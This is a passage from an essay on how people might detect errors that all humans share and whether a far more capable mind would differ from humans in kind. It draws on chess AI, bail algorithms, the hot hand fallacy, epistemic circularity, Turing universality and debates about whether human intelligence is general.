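The experiment suggests that people can learn at least some of what a stronger player knows, even when nobody has put it into words. It can't show how much, because Schut and colleagues deliberately picked ideas that looked teachable. An idea too complicated for any human to learn would probably have failed their selection before a grandmaster saw it.

Other work suggests that much of what strong networks compute is harder to match with human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level and processes each position in a series of layers. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The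 deeper layers may contain ideas that humans lack, or familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

Newer AI programs might teach people better than AlphaGo and AlphaZero because they can use ordinary language. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising machine behaviour, suggests that models' explanations in English could speed up human learning. But its evidence that people have already learned from a superhuman program is still the study by Shin and colleagues.

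In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) scored explanations of chess moves by whether the ideas in them also applied to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly, often describing superficial features of the board instead of ideas a player could reuse. Having the models look for features present after one move and absent after another nearly tripled their average score. The score doesn't measure whether people would learn more from the higher-scoring explanations.

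### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Few decisions outside games come with a complete list of right answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with Himabindu Lakkaraju and other colleagues, studied one of the better cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In New York City, judges decide whether an arrested person should wait for trial at home or in jail. They must by law consider the risk that the person won't come back to court, so the decision depends on a prediction. The researchers trained an algorithm to make the same prediction from the person's record and current charge, then tested whether using it would have led to better decisions than the judges made.

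Judges and algorithms are hard to compare because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The outcomes are known only for released defendants, who aren't a random sample, because judges chose whom to release. Suppose that judges release young defendants only when their families come to court to support them, and that the algorithm has no record of who came. If the released young defendants usually return, the algorithm will predict that young defendants in general will return. It will then recommend releasing the jailed ones too, although the judges may have had good reason to jail them.

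The researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones, since cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss their court date. A stricter judge with 100 similar cases releases 80, and 14 miss theirs. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the researchers remove the riskiest ten. If eight of those ten missed court, only ten of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm has then released as many people as the strict judge, with ten missed dates instead of 14. Everyone in this calculation was actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess what any jailed person would have done.

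The method works only for decisions to jail more people. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm released people whom every judge had jailed, the researchers had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. The algorithm still had an advantage when the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

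The judges' mistakes seem to come at least partly from ranking defendants' risk incorrectly, which being stricter or more lenient overall wouldn't fix. They released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Stricter judges jailed more defendants at every level of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

Judges may still have ranked people well by a different aim. A judge might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to avoid treating racial groups differently. The researchers checked several such aims and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. They couldn't check aims that aren't recorded, such as sparing someone who would lose a job if jailed.

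### Tasks without a score

Anderson and colleagues chose chess because it provides millions of recorded decisions, is hard even for experts and has right answers that a computer can find. Bail decisions are also recorded in large numbers and hard even for experts, but their right answers can only partly be determined. Philosophy, ethics and long-term strategy are hard too, but they mostly lack known right answers to compare people's judgments with.

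The problem in the bail study is more severe in strategy. A government that goes to war never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed at peace. Researchers could compare a strict judge with a lenient one who had similar cases, but they can't find a second country in the same situation that chose differently. The result of one decision is also weak evidence of its quality, since a reckless plan can succeed and a careful one can fail.

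People disagree about what makes one answer to an ethical question better than another, so a count of moral errors would depend on who wrote the answer key. Philosophers can score part of their work, because a logician, and often a computer, can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But most long-running disputes are about whether the premises are true, and philosophers have no equivalent of a chess tablebase to check that.

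Estimating the size of human errors in these fields from their size in games may give too low a figure. Go players learn within hours whether they have won, and they compete for prizes, yet professionals seem to have kept some poor ideas for decades. People who never learn whether they were right could presumably keep worse ideas for longer.

However, a machine's lead over humans might be smaller in these fields. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, which worked only because the rules of chess determine who has won. A machine couldn't learn this way in a field with no such signal. So we have no good way to tell from the chess and Go results whether the gap is larger or smaller outside scoreable tasks.

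Even a small change to a task can alter a stronger player's lead over humans. Lomasov and colleagues studied a network rated about 2750 in ordinary chess, which is higher than nearly all humans. They note that it drops close to amateur level in Chess960, which uses the same pieces and nearly the same rules but shuffles the starting position. This makes a lead in chess a very poor guide to a lead in ethics.

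Benchmarks also help people who learn from a stronger player reject bad ideas. A Go professional who adopts a program's idea can try it in tournaments and drop it if it loses. A person who adopts a program's moral view has no equivalent test. They may have heard better reasons than their own or only more persuasive ones, and the two can feel the same.

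## Looking for errors that all people share

Every method described so far depends on at least some people avoiding the error. If everyone makes the same error, there is no variation to correlate with anything, and no expert disagrees. Reflective equilibrium doesn't help either, because nobody has an intuition that conflicts with the bad rule.

An error that everyone shares isn't necessarily deep. But if everyone had a fault in the standards they use to recognise good reasoning, it would be very hard to detect, because the researchers looking for it would be using those standards too.

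### Checking reasoning with reasoning

The American philosopher William Alston called this kind of problem epistemic circularity. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives the example of a track record. To find out whether eyesight is reliable, a person could list a hundred things they have seen and count how many were really there. But they could only check the list by looking again. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

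Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If eyesight is in fact reliable, and a belief needs only a reliable source to be justified, then the premises are justified and so is the conclusion. But a crystal-ball gazer can make the same argument. If the ball is reliable, its track record, as read from the ball, will show that it is. Alston admitted that this offers "a stone instead of bread" to anyone who wants to know which sources to trust.

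The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time it reads "full", she notes that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full. After fifty such notes, she has a perfect record of the gauge agreeing with the tank, but she would have the same record even if the gauge were broken.

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, pointed out that some faults would show up anyway. If eyesight failed at random, people would see a chair, then no chair, then a horse, and the contradictions would soon make them suspicious. But if it were wrong in the same way every time, there would be no contradictions to notice. Similarly, asking a question twice can expose random errors in reasoning, but a bias that everyone shares will produce the same wrong answer from everyone each time.

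Alston argued on practical grounds that people should keep using their existing ways of forming beliefs, since they can't investigate anything without some of them. He later gave up this defence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, a sceptic can agree that trusting our reasoning is practical and still doubt that the reasoning is any good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave a similar but more hopeful reply in July 2008, in an essay that readers later revisited in *[SEQ RERUN] Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about how well it works and on which problems. Natural selection shaped the brain for survival and not for mathematics, which is a reason for doubt, but it would also have removed brains that were hopeless at learning from experience. He uses his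 brain to work this out because he has nothing else to use. Even someone who decided to trust a computer instead would be making that decision with their brain. He rejects declaring any belief immune from questions. People who lose their religion, he points out, notice that their prayers go unanswered and judge this by standards they already have, without first emptying their minds.

Yudkowsky gives an extreme example. Someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If the urn's maker chose the proportion of red balls at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. The same evidence makes red less likely than white on the first assumption and more likely on the second. Yudkowsky imagines minds that reason in the second way about everything, so the more often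 something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, but they take these failures as a reason to expect the method to work next time.

Such a mind has examined its rule by its own standards, as Yudkowsky recommends, and the rule has passed. Self-examination alone therefore can't distinguish a good reasoner from a hopeless one. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says he aims to get as close to the truth as he can, not to convince a philosopher who starts with no assumptions. His appeal to evolution doesn't solve the problem, because selection can favour a false belief that is easy to form and safe to act on, such as a rat's belief that its last unusual meal made it ill. His reply makes the circularity easier to accept but doesn't remove it. It gives people a good reason to keep checking their beliefs, which should uncover any error that conflicts with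 something else they believe, but would miss an error that doesn't.

### Three coin flips

For about thirty years, specialists shared an error about basketball. Players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Nearly all took 100 shots, from a distance at which they would make about half. On average they made 49% of shots that followed three or more hits in a row and 45% of shots that followed three or more misses. The difference was too small to rule out chance, so the psychologists called the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and most researchers agreed.

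They had assumed that a player with no hot hand would do equally well after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this is wrong for the averages the psychologists used. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and records each flip that comes straight after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
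|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two sequences give nothing to record. The average share over the other six is:

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12

Earlier flips don't affect later ones, and four of the eight recorded flips in the table are heads. The average share falls below one half because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH supplies two of the four heads but gets the same weight as HTT, which supplies a single tail.

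Miller and Sanjurjo describe a $5 ticket for a bet on four flips of a fair coin. It pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If the share is exactly half, or no flip follows a head, the seller flips the coin four more times. The bet looks fair, but of the 16 possible sequences, four win, six lose and six lead to a new round. The ticket is therefore worth only $4, and people who don't know this could lose money by paying $5 for it.

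### Thirty years of expecting one half

The psychologists made the mistake when they calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged those percentages. The effect is larger for streaks of three than for single heads. A player who makes half of 100 shots at random should, on average, have a success rate 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players' success rate was about 4 points higher after three hits than after three misses, so the difference was about 12 points above what chance would produce.

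When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's own success rate, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the NBA was 12 points in one season. Of the 25 players they could compare, 19 did better after hits. The bias is worse in short sequences, and in a repeat of the study with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, the correction moved the difference from −2 points to about +18.

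Miller and Sanjurjo also used a test that avoids the bias. A computer shuffles a player's hits and misses many times and calculates the difference for each new order, which shows what chance would produce. If the real order gives a bigger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. The results were similar.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, agree that the original test was biased, but think the data show much less than this. Most of the evidence comes from one man, Shooter 109. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, then made 16 in a row. Randomly shuffling his shots produced a pattern this strong about once in 10,000 tries. Chance would rarely produce this even among 26 players, so at least one player's shooting wasn't random. Across the whole group, four of eight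 versions of the test gave significant results with Shooter 109 included, and only one did without him.

The other players showed no clear effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a hot hand among them. Ritzwoller and Romano consider it generous to assume that half of all players shoot 3.8 percentage points better after three hits and 3.8 points worse after three misses. By their formula, an experiment would need about 17,000 shots to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The Cornell players took 2,515, which gave the experiment about one chance in four. If the true effect is that small, luck and Shooter 109 must account for much of the 13-point estimate. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that 13 points is instead too low, because three hits in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot.

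Fans could be right that the hot hand exists and still be irrational in exaggerating it. Miller and Sanjurjo report some evidence that people can detect it. In the Cornell experiment, players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher on shots that bettors expected them to make than on the others. In another experiment, semi-professionals ranked their teammates by how much each one's shooting improved after three hits, and the rankings matched the results fairly well (a correlation of about 0.6). Ritzwoller and Romano reply that nobody has yet measured people's beliefs in a way that can be compared directly with the size of the effect.

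The researchers who called the fans' belief an illusion relied on a false belief of their own. It seems to have been extremely common. Miller and Sanjurjo found it in almost all the researchers they talked to and students they surveyed, many of whom defended it with conviction. But the error belonged to one field rather than to all people. Statisticians had published on a closely related bias in 1926 and 1950, and several critics had warned before 2015 that the basketball data were too thin. The error was also shallow, since anyone can check the eight sequences in a minute or two. So an error can last for decades among experts without being deep. We can't infer from this case how many such errors remain, since we know of it only because someone found it.

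### Seeing bias in other people

People might catch more of their own errors if they expected to make them, but most think they are less biased than others. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. The review *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that it begins in childhood, appears across cultures, and shows up in the work of investors, doctors and lawyers.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested whether people see themselves as less biased than others. The 653 participants, from Canada and the United States, read descriptions of seven biases, such as favouring one's own group. They rated how much they and the average respondent showed each bias, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). On average, they gave themselves 4.20 and others 4.73, and they rated themselves lower on all 14 biases in the study.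 If their self-ratings were correct, the true average was 4.20, not 4.73, so as a group they were wrong about themselves, each other or both.

Participants then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves as better than average and had to say how the most objective measure available would rate them. Fifty-eight percent said it would agree with the ratings they had just given.

One explanation for the blind spot is that people judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive, which they rarely find, but judge others by what they do. Mandel and colleagues found more support for another explanation. Participants read that people in general have these biases, so those who believe the researchers should rate the average person as biased. They are not told that they have the biases themselves. As this explanation predicts, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale on average,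 while only about half rated themselves above it, and self-ratings varied more from person to person. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from the way researchers ask about it.

Intelligence doesn't seem to prevent these errors. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2012 study by West and others in which people who scored higher on tests of ability and reflection had larger blind spots about their own biases, although they were generally no less biased on the tasks themselves. A later study of different biases did not find that higher scorers had larger blind spots.

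People who see bias mainly in others can still correct each other, as groups do with the card task, unless they all have the same bias. For example, when everyone expected half of the coin flips after a head to be heads, nobody noticed the mistake in a colleague's work.

### Why probability came late

People may have shared a blind spot about probability for much longer. They had gambled with bones and dice for thousands of years before the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out, in letters of 1654, how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. In one of Pascal's examples, two players stake 32 coins each, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They stop when one leads by two rounds to one. If the leader won the next round, he would have 64 coins. If he lost it, the players would be level and he could claim 32. He is therefore sure of 32 coins and should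 get half of the other 32, for a total of 48. Ancient Greeks could have done this arithmetic, but no known ancient text contains this kind of calculation.

In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why no one developed a theory of probability until the seventeenth century. He considered several explanations that don't involve a fault in reasoning. People may have thought that God or fate decided how dice fell, or had dice too uneven for equal chances, or lacked convenient numerals, or had no commercial use for the theory. Hacking found none of these sufficient. Some surviving ancient dice are well made, and merchants were insuring ships centuries before anyone could calculate the risk. He proposed instead that scholars had lacked a clear concept of one thing being evidence for another. Until the seventeenth century, he argued, a "probable" opinion was one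 that respected authorities approved. Critics, including Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell in 1979, replied that ancient and medieval writers often did treat one thing as evidence for another.

On any of these accounts, people lacked a method or a reason to look for one, but they didn't reject the right method when they saw it. Christiaan Huygens published a short textbook on games of chance within three years of the letters, and mathematicians built on it, which counts against the idea that people had a faulty standard. It is still disquieting that so many able people went without such a simple and useful method, apparently without noticing that anything was missing.

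### Checks that are partly independent

One way to look for errors that all people share is to test predictions, because the results don't depend on what people find convincing. Gamblers had learned from long experience that three dice total 10 more often than 9. This was puzzling because six combinations of numbers make each total, so it seemed plausible that the two were equally likely. Early in the seventeenth century, Galileo counted the orders in which the dice can fall and found 27 ways out of 216 to make 10 but only 25 to make 9, which means the gamblers had noticed a difference of less than one percentage point.

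Researchers studying the hot hand had the outcomes but, unlike dice players, misread them for thirty years. A prediction can expose an error only if people know what the correct theory predicts, and they may get that wrong too.

Formal proof helps find errors that all people share, because each step follows a rule simple enough for a machine to check. The list of eight sequences is a small proof of this kind, and its result holds however strange it seems. But people choose what to prove. A proof about coins doesn't show whether a basketball player resembles a coin, and if everyone accepts a false premise, a machine can derive false conclusions from it without detecting the error.

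People may also be better at recognising a good argument than at thinking of one. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, argued that if the mind worked by principles unrelated to logic, people would be bad at both. In fact they are poor at producing valid conclusions but rather good at telling valid ones from invalid ones. He suggests that people often leave out some possibilities when they set up a problem, but see the omission when someone points it out. This fits the puzzle about the married man looking at a woman, where people don't work through both the case where she is married and the case where she isn't. It could also explain why people neglect base rates in problems about medical tests.

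If Dawes is right, many shared errors are shallow and will disappear once anyone finds the right argument. The success of groups on the card task supports him, but the students' preference for the argument from resemblance in the Linda problem does not. His evidence, like that from any experiment of this kind, also depends on researchers to decide which conclusions count as valid. If they and their participants shared a faulty standard, the participants would appear to recognise good arguments very well.

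### Language models as witnesses

A nonhuman reasoner could in principle notice errors that all people miss. Its agreement with people is stronger evidence that they are right if its errors are more independent of theirs. Suppose three reviewers each overlook a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If they do so independently, all three will overlook it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If they learned from the same teacher and have the same gaps, the figure could be as high as 20%.

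Language models all learn from human writing, much of it shared between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Some questions may have one very tempting wrong answer, but the models would still be poor checks on each other.

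Models also share some errors with people. People, too, find it hard to learn the "one or the other but not both" rules that gave Hu and colleagues' models trouble. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models advising on moral dilemmas favoured doing nothing even more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could change their advice, though it did not change people's answers. Comparisons between versions of the models suggested that both biases came from the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and not from human text alone. Developers have since replaced the models in these 2025 studies with stronger ones, which may have different errors.

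When a language model agrees with people, it adds little evidence that they are right, because it may have learned the belief from them. When it disagrees, it may have found a human error or made one of its own, so someone has to check its reasons. Its answer is stronger evidence if part of its training came from outside human opinion, as AlphaZero's did. A model that practises mathematics with a proof checker gets similar correction, because the checker rejects an invalid step even if everyone would have accepted it.

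## Judging whether a far more capable mind would differ in kind

When a language model disagrees with people, someone can usually check its reasons. Whether people could still do this with a far more capable mind depends on how it differed from theirs. Someone who says that it would differ in kind might mean any of four things:

- It could compute things that people could not compute even with unlimited time and paper.
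- It could solve problems that people could solve in principle, but never in the time they have.
- It could have concepts that nobody could teach to a person.
- It could be free of errors that people would go on making however much teaching they had.

A difference in kind is a gap that more time, memory or teaching could not close. A mind that only worked faster would therefore differ in degree, even if it did in an hour what would take people a million years. Evidence that a mind is faster is often not evidence that it differs in kind. A calculator can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers faster than any person, but it has no concepts that a person lacks.

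### What every computer can compute

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. A rule might tell it to replace a 1 with a 0, move one square to the left and go to rule 5. Turing based the machine on a human clerk working with pencil and paper. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine, a property computer scientists call universality. Ordinary computers have it too, apart from their limited memory, which is why the same laptop can play chess and do accounts. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step method can.

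A person who can follow rules and has unlimited paper and time can compute anything a Turing machine can. If the more capable mind is a computer program, such a person could work through it by hand and get the same answers. An answer that takes a trillion simple steps, at ten seconds per step, would take the person about 317,000 years. The same principle applies to quantum computers, because a Turing machine can compute whatever they can, though sometimes far more slowly.

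Some problems are beyond all of these machines. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong about D in both cases, however fast H runs.

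Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a related theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue that people could never understand some decisions of a superhuman machine. Gödel proved that for any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, there are true statements that can't be proved from those axioms. The machine couldn't prove those statements from the same axioms either, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a gap between the machine and people. Yampolskiy accepts that people with infinite time would be in the same class as the machine, but expects them to fail in practice.

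The claim about computing is probably false, unless physics allows machines that can do more than any Turing machine, and nobody has built one. But universality doesn't imply that people could understand everything such a mind understood. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, producing the right symbols without knowing what they mean. A person who spent 317,000 years carrying out the trillion steps might also not understand what they had computed.

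Universality doesn't rule out persistent errors either. A roulette player who believes that 17 is overdue could work line by line through a correct program for calculating the odds and still bet on 17.

### Deutsch's case that people can understand anything

The British physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes much further. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that people can understand anything that any other mind can. In his view, the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits people only in speed and memory. If someone builds a faster computer, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Everything else is software, and people can acquire new software by learning.

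The astronomer Martin Rees thinks there may be ideas as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if an idea required a special part of the brain, that part would work by exchanging signals with the rest. A device could calculate the same signals, and a person fitted with it would have the idea.

One objection is that the brain isn't universal, because a universal machine needs unlimited memory. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an upper bound of about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 60 terabytes, on what a brain can store, based on about 10¹⁴ connections between brain cells at about 5 bits each. A brain couldn't hold a concept that needed more than this. Deutsch's answer is to add memory, as people already do with notebooks and computers.

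Patel also objected that people already differ greatly in what they seem able to understand. In a national survey of American adults, 21–24% had such poor literacy that they couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, if they acquired the necessary background. He thinks brain defects explain only rare cases, and that most people who can't do such tasks have never had enough reason to learn. His relatives, for example, quickly learned a language they had never wanted to speak when they had to move to a foreign country.

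Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8, which suggests that brains differ from birth. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unknown trait, perhaps in their appearance, that makes adults treat them alike.

An unknown trait is a weak explanation, because it could account for almost any similarity between twins. But the twin studies don't refute Deutsch. They measure test performance, not what a low scorer could learn in fifty years with good teachers. And if someone did fail after fifty years, Deutsch could say that they hadn't wanted it enough. He accepts that no experiment could prove his theory wrong, and defends it by asking anyone who believes in a limit to explain why it exists. That is a fair demand, but a limit can exist even if no one has explained it yet.

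Deutsch's argument also doesn't show what people could learn with the brains they have, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether they could understand a far more capable mind. He thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its cells. By the same reasoning, apes differ from people only in degree.

### Concepts that people might be unable to form

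The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought evolution would weed out bad logicians, but he also thought it had left people with limits. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he argued that any mind with a definite structure can form some ideas and not others, and considers some of those ideas before others. It may therefore be unable to think of some truths, and may never reach others because they come too late in that order. Few people would doubt this of a spider, and Fodor saw no good reason to exempt humans.

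In 1989 the British philosopher Colin McGinn defined this idea. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that property or theory. Dogs are closed to the theory of electrons, even though electrons are not supernatural and another type of mind can understand them.

McGinn argued that people can't grasp the explanation of consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and asked how people could discover that property. In David de Léon's account of the argument, introspection can't reveal it because introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. People also seem unable to form concepts of experiences they can't have. A blind man, for example, can't fully grasp what seeing is like. Studying the brain from outside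 shows cells and signals, and McGinn thought any theory meant to explain those would only add more things of the same sort.

Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, notes that McGinn himself presents this as an intuition, not a strict argument. Arias Domínguez also objects that it fits badly with the history of ideas. For example, physicists have developed many concepts that resemble nothing they can see, such as curved space-time.

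The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish being unable to represent a theory from being unable to imagine what it describes. Physicists can write down quantum mechanics, teach it and use it to make very accurate predictions, though few would claim they can picture what it describes. People might likewise find a correct theory of consciousness and still feel that it left something out. That feeling wouldn't show that they were unable to represent the theory.

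Fodor's general argument is more convincing than McGinn's example. It would be a remarkable coincidence if brains that evolved for survival could form every useful concept. But nobody can give an example of a concept that people can't have, and long failure on a problem is poor evidence that solving it requires one. People took thousands of years to work out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, and the method turned out to be simple.

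A machine could provide better evidence of a difference in kind if it kept making correct predictions with an idea that nobody could learn, even after years of good teaching. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess ideas seemed to learn some of them, but the experimenters had chosen ideas that looked teachable.

### Whether human intelligence is general

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public argument in December 2025 between LeCun, then at Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about how much people can learn. LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they can't remember enough positions to search through them. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general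 intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it more impressive that people invented chess than disappointing that they play it imperfectly.

LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but argue that it wouldn't matter if it were, because people's finite memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general because they don't notice the problems they can't handle.

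People can't learn most rules that take 49 yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Writing out such a rule in full takes one bit for each combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, so the rule takes four bits. With n inputs it takes 2ⁿ bits, and most rules have no shorter description. With 49 inputs it takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, slightly more than the upper bound on what a brain can store.

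But the same arithmetic applies to machines. *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, and storing a rule with 299 inputs would take more than that. So a computer as large as the universe would fail on most rules with 299 inputs, just as people fail on most rules with 49. No physical mind is general in the sense that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. They seem to agree, since they advise AI researchers to aim for specialised systems too.

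Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about the facts than about the word "general". Hassabis means what people could compute in principle, and LeCun means what they can do with the time and memory they have. Neither argument shows that a more capable mind would have concepts that nobody could teach to a person. Even in LeCun's chess example, players understand the rules completely and know that computers beat them by searching further and judging positions better.

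### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms a far more capable mind could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. If it ran 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would finish a year's work in 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A million chimpanzees with a million years to think would presumably not invent algebra. Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run they might achieve the same things.

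Speed and numbers are differences in degree. Only quality could be a difference in kind, and it is the hardest to define, because saying that a mind thinks better doesn't explain what it does differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a partial answer by listing limits of the human brain that other systems need not have, including its number of cells, energy supply, signal speed and memory.

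Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that much of the way people think is a response to three limits.

The first is time. Someone who needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise a tiger would die before seeing them all, and even a long life contains fewer than a million hours of experience. People therefore have to learn from little data, which requires good guesses about what the world is like. A machine can manage with weaker guesses because its makers can give it more data. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 150 words a minute, a person would need more than 5,000 years to say that many words aloud.

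The second limit is computation. People have one brain each, so they break large problems into smaller ones. Someone solving a Rubik's cube will usually complete one side before moving on. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Computer calculations have shown that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but those solutions come from a huge table and follow no plan that a person could summarise. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. Griffiths suggests that such moves may have no particular goal beyond a small expected advantage many moves later.

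The third limit is communication. People can't copy what they know from one brain to another, so they rely on language, teaching and writing. Many machines can learn at once and copy what they learn directly to each other.

If Griffiths is right, a difference in degree can make a mind work very differently. A mind with more computation doesn't need to break a problem into smaller goals, which makes its choices hard for people to follow. But someone who can't explain a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube can still make the moves and see that the cube is solved. Griffiths offers a theory but no experimental test of it. Machines that learn from human writing may also pick up human habits they don't need.

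### An explanation too long to take in

People can check a solution to the cube because it is short. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a way to estimate how much longer an explanation could be before nobody could take it in. They measured human behaviour in bits per second. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word and about one bit per character, because English is so predictable, that makes:

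2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Other tasks give similar figures. A champion at solving the Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The world record for memorising random binary digits works out at 4.9 bits per second. For comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit over a billion bits per second.

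*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that affect the result of a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that rates could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were included. Zheng and Meister's own table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so the figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough guide.

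Suppose a machine discovers something important and writes an explanation. A book of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits by the typist's measure. The table shows how long a person who never slept would need to take in much longer explanations.

| Length of explanation | Equivalent in books | At 10 bits per second | At 45 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ bits | 2,000 | 3 years | 8 months |
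| 10¹² bits | 2 million | 3,200 years | 700 years |

A determined person could get through the shorter explanation, though probably not remember it all. Nobody could get through the longer one, which would take a machine that took in a billion bits per second about 17 minutes.

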